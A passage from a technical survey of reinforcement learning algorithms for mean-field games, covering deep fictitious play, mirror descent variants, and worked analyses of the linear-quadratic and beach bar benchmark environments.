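3. Let the best response play, and add the state-action pairs it produces to a store that also holds pairs from earlier iterations.
4. Train the average-policy network on the whole store, minimising the mean of −log π(a | s).

The loss in step 4 is smallest when the network gives each action the frequency it has in the store. This automatically produces the weighting that fictitious play requires, because a policy that brings nine times as many agents to a state also adds nine times as many records of it. The idea comes from neural fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver developed in 2016 for games with few players and hidden information. The drawback is that the store has to grow with the number of iterations.

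### Summing action values without storing them

The second remedy concerns online mirror descent, which plays a softmax of the sum of all past action values. Adding up networks is as awkward as averaging them, but the sum is already available in another form. If the current policy πₖ is a softmax of the sum so far, divided by the temperature τ, then taking logarithms gives

τ log πₖ(a | s) = (sum of past action values for s and a) − (a number that is the same for every action in s).

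A softmax ignores any number that it adds to all actions equally. The next policy is therefore

πₖ₊₁ = softmax( (Qₖ₊₁ + τ log πₖ) / τ ),

where Qₖ₊₁ holds the action values of πₖ. The program needs only the latest values and the latest policy.

In the two-place game with τ = 1, suppose 60% of the population is at A. The action values are 0.40 and 0.20, and the logarithms of 0.6 and 0.4 are −0.51 and −0.92. Adding each logarithm to its action value gives −0.11 and −0.72. The softmax of these sums gives A a probability of 0.65, the same result as adding up all the earlier values.

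This rearrangement is the Munchausen trick, which Vieillard and colleagues introduced for single agents in 2020. In a game with several steps, the network learns the sum Q + τ log π directly. Its training target adds τ log π for the current action and subtracts the same term for the next action, so that these terms don't accumulate along the path.

The new policy also maximises its expected action value minus τ times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous policy. As in the proximal-point method, this penalty does not bias the equilibrium because the reference policy changes at each iteration. Laurière and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the rearranged algorithm produces the same policies as ordinary mirror descent.

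In their experiments, deep mirror descent converged faster than deep fictitious play in every game. One likely reason is that fictitious play takes smaller and smaller steps. Mirror descent also does not need to store old experience. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) applies the same technique to learning from recorded data.

### Three errors in one algorithm

DEDA-FP is designed for games with continuous states and actions. In each iteration it trains a best response with SAC or PPO, trains a second network, the average policy, to imitate all the best responses so far, and then fits the density model described above, a normalizing flow, to trajectories of the average policy.

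Magnino and colleagues define an error for each part. The best-response error b is the reward that the learned response falls short of a true best response. The policy error p is the distance between the imitating network and the true average of past policies, and the density error d is the distance between the normalizing flow and the mean field that the average policy really produces. If small changes in policy cause only small changes in the mean field and in rewards, the exploitability after k iterations is below

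C₀e₀ + (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ⁻¹ [ (i + 1) bᵢ₊₁ + C₁ (pᵢ₊₁ + dᵢ₊₁) + C₂/i ],

where e₀ is the initial density error and C₀, C₁ and C₂ are constants.

The policy and density errors enter as averages over the run, so a constant small error adds a constant small amount. The best-response error in iteration i is weighted by i + 1. If it stays at 0.01 in every iteration, it adds about 0.5 to the upper limit on exploitability after 100 iterations and about 5 after 1,000. The error has to shrink at least as fast as 1/i for its contribution to stay bounded, and faster for it to disappear. Extra training time would therefore tighten the guarantee more in later iterations than in early ones. The true exploitability may be much lower than this limit, but the theorem does not establish that running DEDA-FP for longer is enough to reach an equilibrium.

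Another source of policy error, which more data cannot remove, is that the network describes the actions in each state with a single bell curve, given by a mean and a standard deviation. If half the past best responses move 0.3 to the left and half move 0.3 to the right, the best-fitting curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. About a quarter of the agents would then move less than 0.1, although none of the best responses does so.

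### Policies that depend on the population

All the policies so far depend only on the time step and the agent's own state, which is enough as long as the population always starts from the same distribution.

Suppose that agents in the two-place game start at one of the places and lose 0.1 if they move before collecting their reward. If everyone starts at A, a quarter of them leave in equilibrium, and those who stay and those who leave both receive 0.25 after the loss for moving. If only 80% start at A, one in sixteen of them should leave. If a quarter of them left instead, only 60% of the population would remain at A, and those who stayed would receive 0.40 while those who left would receive 0.10. Common noise causes the same difficulty during a game, since a shock can put the population into any of several distributions, and the share of agents who should move depends on the distribution.

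Wu, Lauriere and colleagues (2025), in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise*, therefore train a master policy, π(a | s, μ), which takes the current mean field as an additional input and should be an equilibrium policy from every starting distribution. The method is a form of deep mirror descent:

```
choose a set of starting distributions and a policy
repeat:
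    for each starting distribution, simulate a population
        under the policy and record its mean field
    empty the store of experience
    let a representative agent play against all the recorded
        mean fields, store its steps and train the Q-network
    set the policy to a softmax of the network's output
```

Mixing experience from all the starting distributions in one replay buffer prevents the network from forgetting the first distribution while it trains on the last. Emptying the buffer between iterations is safe because the previous policy already contains the sum of past action values. With common noise, the network also receives the full sequence of shocks so far as input.

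Wu and colleagues also change the training target. Deep mirror descent evaluates the policy from the previous iteration, whereas their network evaluates the policy it is currently learning, which they found more stable. Their proof that the network reproduces the sum of action values still assumes the previous policy, so it doesn't exactly cover the program they run. In tests on seven games, the method converged better than a deep version of fictitious play with population-dependent policies. Its performance on starting distributions outside the training set depends on how well the network generalises.

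A mean field is also a large input. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells it consists of 10,000 numbers, or several times as many if it includes actions. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, learn a shorter summary,

m = Σₛ,ₐ ν(s, a) f(s, a),

where f assigns a short list of numbers to each state-action pair. In their routing game, goods travel from one of 5 origins to one of 5 destinations through two layers of 4 nodes. There are 25 origin-destination pairs with 16 routes each, so the full distribution has 400 entries. Delays, however, depend only on the traffic on each of the 56 links. An f that records which links a route uses reduces 400 numbers to 56 without losing anything that affects rewards. The learner has to discover such an f from data.

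The summary is an input to a learned model of rewards and movement, while the policies still depend only on the agent's own state and the step. Makkar and colleagues work with recorded data, which may contain little information about some policies. Their algorithm cautiously estimates each candidate policy's reward and generously estimates what an agent could earn by deviating from it. It then chooses the policy with the smallest difference between the two estimates. This difference is an upper bound on the policy's exploitability. In the routing game, networks with the summary predicted rewards better and led to policies closer to equilibrium than networks of the same size that did not fully exploit this structure. The game has only one step, so it does not test the harder case in which the summary changes over time.

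Makkar and colleagues also prove that the current summary does not always determine the value of an action. Two populations can have the same summary now and follow different policies afterwards. If one is about to crowd into A and the other into B, the reward for moving to A will be 0 with the first population and 1 with the second. A value network that receives only the current summary assigns the move the same value in both cases. The missing information has to come from the population's recorded or predicted path.

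### Sampling only the shocks

Common noise creates too many possible sequences of shocks to compute exactly, but an individual agent's moves may still be simple and well understood. In their comparison of three approaches, Wibault and colleagues explain that hybrid structural methods use this knowledge and sample only what they cannot enumerate.

| Approach | Individual moves | Common shocks |
|---|---|---|
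| Dynamic programming | Exact average | Exact average |
| Hybrid structural method | Exact average | Sampled |
| Reinforcement learning | Sampled | Sampled |

Structural Policy Gradient (SPG), a hybrid method from 2025, samples several sequences of shocks in each iteration. For each sequence, it runs the forward equation to get the exact mean field, then works backwards to compute the expected return from every state. It then changes the policy's parameters in the direction that increases the average return over the sampled sequences.

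In RSPG, the version that Wibault and colleagues developed, this last step accounts for how a change of policy affects an agent's own moves and rewards but treats the mean field as fixed, as a selfish agent would when considering whether to deviate. If the step also accounted for the effect on the mean field, it would optimize toward the social optimum.

The variance falls because an agent's return depends on two kinds of luck. If G is the return and z the sequence of shocks, then

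Var(G) = Var( E[G | z] ) + E[ Var(G | z) ].

The first term is the variation due to the shocks, and the second is the variation between agents who experience the same shocks. Exact averaging over individual moves removes the second term. In the two-place game with an even split, half the agents earn 0.5 and half earn 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.04. Suppose a coin toss also adds or subtracts 0.1 for everyone, with a variance of 0.01. The return of one randomly chosen agent then has a variance of 0.05, while the exact average for one coin toss has a variance of 0.01. A reinforcement learning method would need five times as many independent samples as exact averaging to estimate the mean return equally well.

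For small state spaces, exact averaging need not take longer than simulating agents. In a test with 100 states and 7 actions on a graphics card, Wibault and colleagues' software took 0.30 milliseconds to update the mean field exactly and 0.44 milliseconds to update it from simulated agents. The advantage disappears when individual states have many dimensions, because exact averaging has to process every state. It also requires known transition probabilities.

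RSPG, short for Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient, adds memory to SPG for games in which agents observe only a public signal, such as prices. Agents remember only the public signals, so they all have the same memory, and a recurrent neural network needs to update it only once per step. The mean field remains a distribution over places. If agents could also remember their own pasts, the program would have to track the distribution over personal histories, and with ten places there are 10²⁰ possible paths of 20 steps.

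The restriction loses nothing if an agent's private past adds no information about the population beyond the agent's current state and the public history. An investor, for instance, can learn little about the economy from past trades beyond what prices and the current portfolio already show. Wibault and colleagues acknowledge that this condition does not always hold and treat it as an approximation.

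In experiments by Wibault and colleagues, SPG and RSPG converged about ten times faster in wall-clock time than the purely sample-based methods. Lower variance explains only part of the speedup, since the sample-based methods also spent time simulating individual agents between mean-field updates. RSPG converged stably in every test, but the researchers have not proved that it always will.

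## The linear-quadratic environment

Most mean-field games have no formula for their equilibrium. The main exception is linear-quadratic games, in which agents move by linear equations and have quadratic costs. This structure can reduce finding an equilibrium to solving one short differential equation, so researchers often test new algorithms on these games first.

### Agents that stay close to the average

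The version that later benchmarks adapt comes from Perrin and colleagues. Agents stand on a line of 100 positions, and m is the population's mean position. An agent at x that takes action a moves to

x′ = x + [K(m − x) + a] Δ + σε√Δ,

rounded to the nearest position. Δ is the length of a time step, ε is random noise that differs between agents, and K is the strength of a pull towards the mean that acts on agents whatever they do. The reward for each step is

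r = [−½a² + q a(m − x) − ½κ(m − x)²] Δ,

and at the end of the game each agent receives −½c(m − x)². The first term makes effort costly, the second is a small bonus for moving towards the mean, and the third penalises distance from it. The game lasts 30 steps, with Δ = 0.1, K = 1, q = 0.01, κ = 0.5, c = 1 and σ = 3. Actions are whole numbers from −37 to 37.

If an agent 10 positions from the mean takes no action, it moves one position closer in a step, apart from noise, and loses 2.5. The underlying model comes from a 2015 study of systemic risk by Carmona, Fouque and Sun, in which the positions represent banks' reserves and the actions are borrowing and lending.

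### Deriving the equilibrium

The game has an exact solution if time is continuous, the line has no ends and actions can be any number. Write d = m − x for an agent's distance from the mean, and suppose for now that m is constant. Then d changes at the average rate −(Kd + a). A reasonable guess is that the lowest expected cost from time t onward is ½η(t)d², plus a term for future noise that doesn't depend on d. The agent should choose the action that minimises its current cost plus the change in its future cost:

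½a² − q a d + ½κd² − ηd(Kd + a).

The derivative with respect to a is a − qd − ηd. Setting it to zero gives

a = (q + η)(m − x).

With this action, the expression above equals ½d² [κ − (q + η)² − 2Kη]. The guess is correct if this and the change in η over time, ½η′d², add up to zero. Hence

η′ = η² + 2(K + q)η − (κ − q²),

with η = c at the end of the game. This is a Riccati equation, and it can be solved backwards from the final time. The running cost is never negative as long as q² ≤ κ, which holds easily here.

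The assumption that m is constant is correct. The average of m − x over the population is zero by definition, so the average pull and the average action are also zero, and the mean stays where it started. The mean also cannot drift merely because every agent expects it to. If it did, each agent would add a common term β to its action, and in equilibrium β would have to satisfy β′ = (K + q)β and be zero at the end, which is possible only if β is zero throughout.

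Far from the end of the game, η is nearly constant. Setting η′ = 0 gives

η² + 2.02η − 0.4999 = 0, so η ≈ 0.223.

It rises to 0.27 ten steps before the end, 0.41 five steps before and 1 at the end, because the final penalty increases the total penalty for distance.

For most of the game, an agent's action is about 0.233 times its distance from the mean. An agent 10 positions away chooses an action of 2.33, which moves it 0.23 positions in one step. The built-in pull moves it one whole position in the same step, so about four-fifths of the movement towards the mean would happen even if no agent acted.

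As a result, a poor policy does not do much worse than the best one. In the continuous version, an agent that starts 25 positions from the mean has an expected total cost of about 74 under the best policy and about 84 if it never acts. If half the population starts 25 positions to the left of the mean and half 25 to the right, the final standard deviation is about 1.7 positions under the best policy and 2.5 if nobody acts. On a line of 100 positions, both distributions look like a single narrow peak, so a plot of the population is weak evidence that an algorithm has learned anything.

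### Fictitious play and the 1/k curve

Perrin and colleagues ran an exact version and a model-free version of fictitious play on this game. The model-free version used Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a random action 20% of the time, and estimated the mean field from samples. In both versions, a population that began as two separate bell-shaped groups merged into one. Exploitability fell at a rate close to 1/k after k rounds in the exact version, and more slowly in the model-free version.

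A rate of 1/k is what Perrin and colleagues prove for continuous-time fictitious play in monotone games, but this game is not monotone. The crowd affects the reward mainly through −½κ(m − x)². For two distributions μ and μ′ with means m and m′, the difference in this term at position x is

−½κ(m² − m′²) + κx(m − m′).

The monotonicity sum multiplies this difference by μ(x) − μ′(x) and adds up over all positions. The first part is the same everywhere, so it cancels, because the shares in each distribution add up to 1. What remains is

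κ(m − m′) Σₓ x[μ(x) − μ′(x)] = +κ(m − m′)².

Monotonicity requires this quantity to be zero or negative, but it is positive whenever the means differ, because the agents prefer to be near one another. The game also breaks two other assumptions of the theorem, since the pull K makes movement depend on the population and the bonus q a(m − x) makes the value of an action depend on the mean.

The 1/k curve has a simpler explanation if fictitious play starts from uniformly random actions. Moves to the left and right cancel, so the mean stays in place as long as few agents reach the ends of the line. Rewards and movement depend on the crowd only through its mean, which is already at its equilibrium value, so the first best response and every later one are the equilibrium policy. After k rounds, the initial random policy has weight 1/k in the average policy, whose exploitability is exactly 1/k of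 the initial value.

In that case, the curve shows only how quickly the starting point's influence on an average fades. Best-response iteration, which discards the old policy, would finish in one round, so the game fails the baseline check that Magnino and colleagues recommend.

### Proofs for actor-critic learning

Linear-quadratic games have been more useful for proving that reinforcement learning can find an equilibrium at all. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Actor-Critic Provably Finds Nash Equilibria of Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games*, study games that run forever, in which agents minimise their long-run average cost. In one dimension, an agent's position follows

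x′ = Ax + Ba + Ām + b₀ + noise,

where A, B, Ā and b₀ are fixed numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of x², a² and m². Agents therefore try to stay near zero instead of near each other, and the population affects them by pushing them around.

For any fixed m, the best policy is a straight line, a = −kx + b. The algorithm learns it without knowing the rules of the game. The actor uses the critic's value estimates to adjust first the slope k and then the intercept b. This order works because the part of the cost that depends on b has the same minimum for every slope. The algorithm then replaces m with the mean that the new policy produces and repeats the process.

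Fu and colleagues prove that the policy and the mean converge to the unique equilibrium with high probability. After each round, the error in the mean is at most L₀ times its previous value, plus a small learning error. The theorem assumes that L₀ is below 1 and that the individual agent's Riccati equation has a unique positive definite solution.

The first condition can fail even when the iteration converges quickly. For example, let x′ = 0.5x + a + 0.5m + 2 + noise, with cost x² + a². The best response to a mean of m has a mean of 0.8 + 0.2m. Starting from m = 0, the iteration gives 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992, and converges to 1, with the error shrinking to a fifth of its size in every round. The theorem doesn't cover this game because L₀ is above 1.

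A long-run version of Perrin and colleagues' game cannot meet the condition either, for a more basic reason. Agents want to be wherever the mean is, so the best response to any constant mean reproduces it. An error in m therefore never shrinks, and every position on the line is an equilibrium. The finite-horizon game avoids this problem only because the starting distribution determines the mean.

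uz Zaman, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Discrete-Time Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games*, allow the mean to change over time. Their agents follow x′ = Ax + Ba + noise and pay for effort and for distance from the mean. The difficulty is that the best action now depends on where the mean will be in future, which an ordinary learning algorithm cannot observe. Under a condition on the strength of agents' responses, however, the equilibrium mean follows a linear rule, m′ = Fm. An agent that knows F and the current mean can predict the rest, so adding m to the agent's state turns the task into a standard control problem.

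The algorithm alternates between actor-critic learning for a given F and a simulator that computes the new F. The proof gives explicit numbers of rounds and samples, and allows samples from a trajectory that has not yet settled into its long-run pattern. The guarantee is loose, because the bound on the critic's squared error after T steps is of order (log T)⁶/√T, which is still about 7,000 after a million steps.

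In this game the equilibrium value of F is A, so the mean moves as it would if nobody acted. Agents then only have to correct their own random deviations from the mean, and those corrections average out to zero. The condition of uz Zaman and colleagues also requires the absolute value of F to be less than 1, so their theorem covers only populations whose mean drifts to zero by itself. It excludes the case used in later benchmark versions, A = 1, where agents stay put unless they act or noise moves them.

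### Common noise and hidden information

Perrin and colleagues also tested a version with common noise, in which a shared shock ξ affects everyone's movement. The noise term becomes σ(ρξ + √(1 − ρ²)ε)√Δ, with ρ = 0.5. The two groups still merge, and the combined crowd drifts with the shocks. Exact fictitious play again reduced exploitability at a rate of about 1/k, and Q-learning was slower.

The shocks make the decision only slightly harder. On an infinite line, a shock moves x and m by the same amount, so it cancels out of m − x and leaves the equation for η and the formula for the action unchanged. An agent only needs to know the current mean.

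Wu and colleagues removed the pull K from the movement rule, lengthened the time step to Δ = 1 and limited actions to whole numbers from −3 to 3. They used the game to compare policies that depend on the population with policies that don't. On starting distributions not used in training, the three methods with population-independent policies all had an exploitability of 0. The two with population-dependent policies had exploitabilities of 8.20 (mirror descent) and 22.78 (fictitious play). In the other games they tested, the population-dependent methods did better.

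According to Wu and colleagues, this happens because moving is penalised less than being far from the others, so a policy can send everyone to one particular position wherever they start. Whole-number actions help to make this stable. Suppose, leaving noise aside, that all agents stand together and take one step to the right. An agent that stays behind avoids an effort penalty of 0.5, but it loses 0.25 at every later step until it catches up, and catching up brings a penalty of about 0.5 again. If actions could be any number, an agent would do better by moving slightly less far than everyone else, so moving together in this way would not be an equilibrium.

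When moving was penalized too heavily, every algorithm learned to stay in place. Wu and colleagues call the game "considerably easier" than their others and leave to future work the search for settings in which observing the population matters. The ranking of algorithms also changed. In the version without common noise, fictitious play converged faster than mirror descent. Mirror descent penalizes rapid policy changes, which slows it down when the right policy is this simple.

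Wibault and colleagues made the game partially observable. Agents see their own position and the population's mean position, but not the time step, the shock or the full distribution. The population starts evenly spread over 100 positions. A common shock pushes everyone left or right, with equal probability, for the first eight steps, and after step 20 the push reverses. Each push moves agents five positions per step, while their own actions can move them at most three.

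The methods without memory did poorly, while RSPG, which remembers past signals, reached the lowest or second-lowest exploitability of the five methods. This gap is a little surprising, since the public signal is the number the formula requires. On an endless line, a memoryless agent would lack only the time step, which matters mainly near the end of the episode.

The advantage of memory probably comes from the ends of the line. The first push would carry everyone 40 positions, but agents that reach the end stop there while the others catch up. An agent near the end can save effort by waiting for the crowd, provided it knows a push is under way. It needs two consecutive observations of the mean to know this. If this is right, the test does reward memory, but because the line has ends, which the linear-quadratic solution leaves out.

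### What the formula can check

A known solution can show where an algorithm goes wrong. The formula gives the correct action for every position and time, while exploitability is a single number for the whole policy. If a learned policy chooses an action of 5 at 10 positions from the mean, where the correct action is about 2.3, comparing it with the formula shows the error even if agents rarely get there.

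The formula solves the continuous game, but programs simulate a discrete one. With steps of length 0.1 and no rounding, the best action far from the end is 0.219 times the distance from the mean, instead of 0.233. Restricting actions to whole numbers adds further error, since an agent within about two positions of the mean should usually do nothing. The gap is much larger in Wu and colleagues' version because its steps are longer. The continuous formula gives an action of 0.71 times the distance, but the best action in discrete time is 0.50 times the distance, even before the limit of three positions applies. An algorithm that solved that game perfectly would appear to be wrong by almost a third if it were compared with the continuous formula.

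Comparing the two solutions is a good way to measure discretisation error. To measure learning error separately, the reference has to be the discrete game's own solution, which backward induction provides.

Agreement with the formula is also limited evidence about mean-field learning, because the population affects agents only through its mean, m. An agent faces the same decision problem whether the population is gathered in the middle or split between the two ends, as long as the mean is the same. Without common noise, m is constant at equilibrium, so an algorithm could represent the whole population by one number and still solve the game. Success therefore does not show that the algorithm can track a changing distribution or respond to local crowding.

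### When selfish agents do what a planner would

The game also cannot show whether an algorithm has found an equilibrium or a social optimum, because the two coincide. A planner would never give the population a nonzero average action. It would cost effort and move everyone together, without bringing anyone closer to the mean. The planner's task is therefore to reduce the variance v of positions around a constant mean. If all agents use a = g(m − x), then

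v′ = −2(K + g)v + σ²,

and the average cost per unit of time is ½(g² − 2qg + κ)v. Suppose the planner's lowest future cost is ½ηv plus a term for noise. The best g minimises

½(g² − 2qg + κ)v − η(K + g)v,

which gives g = q + η. Substituting this back, and requiring the change in ½ηv to balance the cost, gives

η′ = (q + η)² + 2Kη − κ,

the same equation as before, with the same final value c. A selfish agent ignores its effect on the mean, but here the effect does no harm on balance. A small shift of the mean to the right brings it closer to some agents and takes it further from others, and at equilibrium the gains and losses cancel.

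This matters for methods such as two-timescale Q-learning, where the learning rates determine which of the two solutions the algorithm finds. In this game, both settings of the rates should produce the same policy, so a wrong choice could go unnoticed.

In other linear-quadratic games, the equilibrium differs from the planner's optimum. In the example with x′ = 0.5x + a + 0.5m + 2 + noise, the equilibrium mean is 1 and the average action is −2, so the cost is 1² + 2² = 5, excluding the cost of noise. A planner would hold the mean at 0 with the same average action, for a cost of 4. Selfish agents don't move the mean to 0 because each one ignores that its own position adds to the push on everyone else.

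A small change to the game of Perrin and colleagues has a similar effect. Suppose agents want to be at half the mean position, so that the penalty is ½κ(x − ½m)². An agent at the mean gains ½κm per unit of distance it moves towards zero. A planner who moves the whole population gains only ¼κm, because everyone's target moves as well, so selfish agents put too much effort into moving. The equilibrium and the social optimum also require different policies in the linear-quadratic trading problem of Angiuli and colleagues.

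## The beach bar environment

In the beach bar game, people on a hot beach want to be near the bar but away from the crowd. Agents respond to the number of others in their own spot, whereas in the linear-quadratic game they respond only to the population's average position. Perrin and colleagues introduced the beach bar game in 2020 alongside their linear-quadratic test, and Isobe and colleagues now call it a standard benchmark.

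### From El Farol to the beach

The idea comes from El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. People can't consult one another and know only how many came in past weeks.

Any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because everyone goes if they all expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd. In Arthur's simulations, each agent therefore had its own handful of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance never stopped fluctuating, but its average always converged to 60. In 1999, Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline let the agents' rules evolve and found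 no tendency towards a long-term equilibrium, although Arthur had expected cleverer rules to make no qualitative difference.

The beach bar game keeps the dislike of crowds from the El Farol problem but removes the need to predict attendance, since in the equilibrium of an infinite population exactly 60% would go to El Farol every week. It also removes the differences between agents, because everyone on the beach follows the same policy.

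Fictitious play is a little like the weekly learning of Arthur's agents, except that all agents share one forecast, the average of past crowds. If Arthur's agents all forecast this way, they would all go to the bar or all stay home.

### The rules of the 2020 game

The beach is a ring of |X| places, one of which has the bar. At each step, an agent stays where it is or moves one place to the left or right, and noise may push it by one more place:

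x′ = x + a + ε.

The published definition has an error in the probabilities of the noise ε. It gives the values 1, 0 and −1 a probability of (1 − p)/2 each, and these add up to 1 only if p is 1/3. The probability of 0 should be p, the chance that the noise has no effect. The *Environments* documentation for MFGLib, an open-source library, lists such a parameter for this game, with a default value of 0.5.

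The other correction concerns the reward. Perrin and colleagues describe its first term as the distance to the bar and give it a plus sign, which would reward agents for staying away. It has to measure nearness instead. If d(x) is the distance from place x to the bar, the simplest corrected reward is

r(x, a, μ) = −d(x) − |a|/|X| − log μ(x).

The second term is a small penalty for moving, 0.01 per move on a beach with 100 places. The third term is larger at places with fewer people. Halving the crowd at a place adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the reward there, whether its share of the population falls from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2%.

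### A beach with five places

With five places and free movement, the equilibrium has a simple formula. Suppose that agents can choose any place at no cost and that there is no noise. The bar's own place is at distance 0, two places are at distance 1 and two are at distance 2. In equilibrium, all occupied places must give the same reward c:

−d(x) − log μ(x) = c, so μ(x) = exp(−d(x)) / exp(c).

The shares have to add up to 1, which gives exp(c) = 1 + 2e⁻¹ + 2e⁻² ≈ 2.006 and c ≈ 0.70.

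| Distance from the bar | Share at each such place | −log of the share | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 2.70 | 0.70 |

Listed in order around the beach, with the bar in the middle, the shares of the crowd are 0.07, 0.18, 0.50, 0.18 and 0.07. Each extra unit of distance from the bar reduces the crowd by a factor of e ≈ 2.7, which exactly compensates for being farther away. No place stays empty, because the reward at an empty place would be infinite.

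How tightly the population gathers around the bar depends heavily on the unit of distance. On a ring of 100 places with free movement, if each place counts as one unit, about 93% of the population gathers within two places of the bar. If the whole ring counts as one unit, the bar is only 1.65 times as crowded as the opposite side of the beach.

### First results

Perrin and colleagues tested fictitious play on a beach with 100 places over 15 steps, starting with the population spread evenly. As in the linear-quadratic game, they ran an exact version and one with Q-learning. Both quickly produced a sharp peak around the bar. Exploitability fell at a rate of about 1/k after k rounds in the exact version and more slowly with Q-learning.

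Unlike the linear-quadratic game, this one meets the conditions of their theorem for continuous-time fictitious play, which predicts the 1/k rate. That rate is better than the 1/√k they conjecture for the discrete algorithm in general. The reason may be that, as in the five-place version, each best response sends everyone to the place that is emptiest relative to its equilibrium share. This keeps any place from getting far ahead or behind, so the error in the average is only about one round's worth of agents.

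The 15-step limit also affects the shape of the crowd. Agents can walk at most 15 places, and 69 of the 100 starting places are further than that from the bar. The final peak therefore shows a crowd that is still arriving, which the free-movement formula does not describe.

### Six versions of the beach

Later versions changed the beach, the crowd penalty or what agents know.

| Version | Beach | Crowd penalty | Main feature |
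|---|---|---|---|
| Perrin and colleagues, 2020 | Ring of 100 places | Logarithmic | The original game |
| Perrin and colleagues, 2020 | Ring of 100 places | Logarithmic | The bar may close |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Line of 11 places | Logarithmic | The bar may close; policies observe the crowd |
| Magnino and colleagues, 2025 | Continuous interval | Linear | Agents respond to density at a point |
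| Wibault and colleagues, 2026 | 100 places | Logarithmic | The bar may close; agents don't know the time |
| Magnino and colleagues, 2026 | Line of 7 places | Linear | The crowd has settled |

### A bar that may close

Perrin and colleagues added common noise by giving the bar a 0.5 probability of closing halfway through a 30-step game. If it closes, everyone's reward loses the nearness term but keeps the movement penalty and the crowd term. In the computed equilibrium, people start to move away from the bar before the halfway point. They then spread out evenly if it closes or return if it stays open.

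Agents leave before the bar closes only because they can move just one place per step. An agent still at the bar when it closes is in the thickest part of the crowd and can get away only slowly. An agent that waits a little further out is less near the bar but has a head start in leaving the crowd.

This is common noise in its simplest form, a single coin toss with two possible histories, so a program can still compute the mean field exactly for each one. The game tests whether a policy prepares for a shock and responds to it, but not whether an algorithm can handle too many histories to list.

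Wu and colleagues' version has 11 places in a line. When the bar closes, their printed reward drops the crowd term but keeps the bar's attraction, which would draw everyone to a closed bar. This is probably a mistake, since they also write that their shock follows the 2020 game.

The beach bar tests used starting crowds that the algorithms had not seen in training. After 200 training iterations, mirror descent had an exploitability of 22 when its policy could observe the crowd and 62 when it could not. Fictitious play with a policy that observed the crowd reached 40, and the other two methods without this information were above 80. Even the best of these policies was far from equilibrium. In the linear-quadratic game, by contrast, policies that ignored the population had zero exploitability, so the beach bar is the better test of whether agents use what they observe about the crowd.

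### A continuous beach

Magnino and colleagues tested DEDA-FP, which learns the crowd's density with a neural network, on a continuous beach that runs from 0 to 1, with the bar at 0.5. Agents move by up to 0.3 per step, noise shifts them by up to 0.1, and the game lasts ten steps. The reward is

r = −C₁(x − 0.5)² − C₂ μ(x) − C₃ a²,

where μ(x) is the density at x. The crowd penalty is now linear.

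Magnino and colleagues compared DEDA-FP with two simpler versions that had no density model and instead estimated μ(x) by smoothing the positions of simulated agents. DEDA-FP produced a smoother crowd distribution around the bar. Exploitability was about the same for all three over four runs.

The shape of the equilibrium may explain why the density model did not reduce exploitability. With free movement and no noise, C₁(x − 0.5)² + C₂μ(x) has to be constant, so

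μ(x) = 1 + (C₁/C₂) [1/12 − (x − 0.5)²],

as long as C₁ is at most 6C₂. This is an upside-down parabola. Smoothing lowers such a curve by the same amount everywhere except near the ends of the beach, and a constant change in reward doesn't affect anyone's choice. Near the ends, smoothing makes the beach look emptier than it is, because part of the smoothing curve covers the empty space beyond it. But few agents are there when the bar's attraction is strong. A crowd with narrow peaks would be a harder test of density estimation.

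### A bar whose closing time is hidden

Wibault and colleagues used the closing bar to test memory. The beach again has 100 places and the game lasts 30 steps, but the bar's location changes from game to game. Agents move up to five places per step. They know their own position, the population's mean position, where the bar is and whether it is open, but not the current step.

The bar closes at step 15 with probability 0.5. If it does, agents next to it lose 100, and this penalty already applies at step 14, before anyone can tell whether the bar will close. An agent next to the bar at step 14 therefore loses 50 on average, while an agent one place further away gives up only one unit of nearness. After closure, the crowd term is ten times as strong.

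An agent that knew the time would move away from the bar at step 14 and return if it stayed open. But once the crowd has settled around the bar, an agent without memory sees the same thing at step 13 as at step 10, so it has to either stay close throughout and risk the penalty or keep away even when there is no danger.

The results match this reasoning. Of the five methods that Wibault and colleagues compared, only the two with memory, RSPG and a recurrent version of PPO, learned to leave just before the possible closing time. The three memoryless methods had high exploitability. Even an ideal policy would have positive exploitability here, because the perfectly informed deviator can remain next to a bar that will stay open while everyone else leaves.

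The agents need to remember only the time. They start evenly spread over every location except the bar's, and the only common shock is the bar's closure. In equilibrium, the mean field therefore depends only on the time, the bar's location and whether the bar is open, so a memoryless policy with a clock as an extra input would have all the information it needs. Success in this environment shows that a recurrent network can learn to track time from public signals, but not that it can infer an unknown population distribution from them.

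### Why the game is easy to solve

The original game belongs to the easiest class of games with real interaction. Movement doesn't depend on the crowd, and the crowd term is monotone. For two distributions μ and μ′, the monotonicity sum is

−Σₓ [log μ(x) − log μ′(x)] × [μ(x) − μ′(x)].

The two brackets always have the same sign, because the logarithm increases with the share. The sum is therefore negative whenever the distributions differ. The linear penalty is monotone as well.

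This makes the beach bar a good test for algorithms whose proofs assume monotonicity. Isobe and colleagues used it to compare mirror descent with a fixed reference policy against their own method, which keeps updating the reference. Only their method came close to equilibrium. In the five-place version, a penalty of weight λ for departing from an even spread changes the equilibrium share at distance d from the bar, which is proportional to exp(−d) without the penalty and to exp(−d/(1 + λ)) with it. With λ = 1, the share at the bar falls from 50% to 34%, and more iterations of the fixed-reference method can't correct this.

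### Private and common interest coincide

A less obvious property of the logarithmic penalty is that selfish agents do exactly what a planner would want. With free movement, the population's average reward is

Σₓ μ(x) [−d(x) − log μ(x)] = −(average distance) + H(μ),

where H(μ) = −Σ μ(x) log μ(x) is the entropy of the crowd, a measure of how evenly it is spread. In the full game, the average movement cost is subtracted as well. The planner's problem is therefore to balance nearness, movement and entropy.

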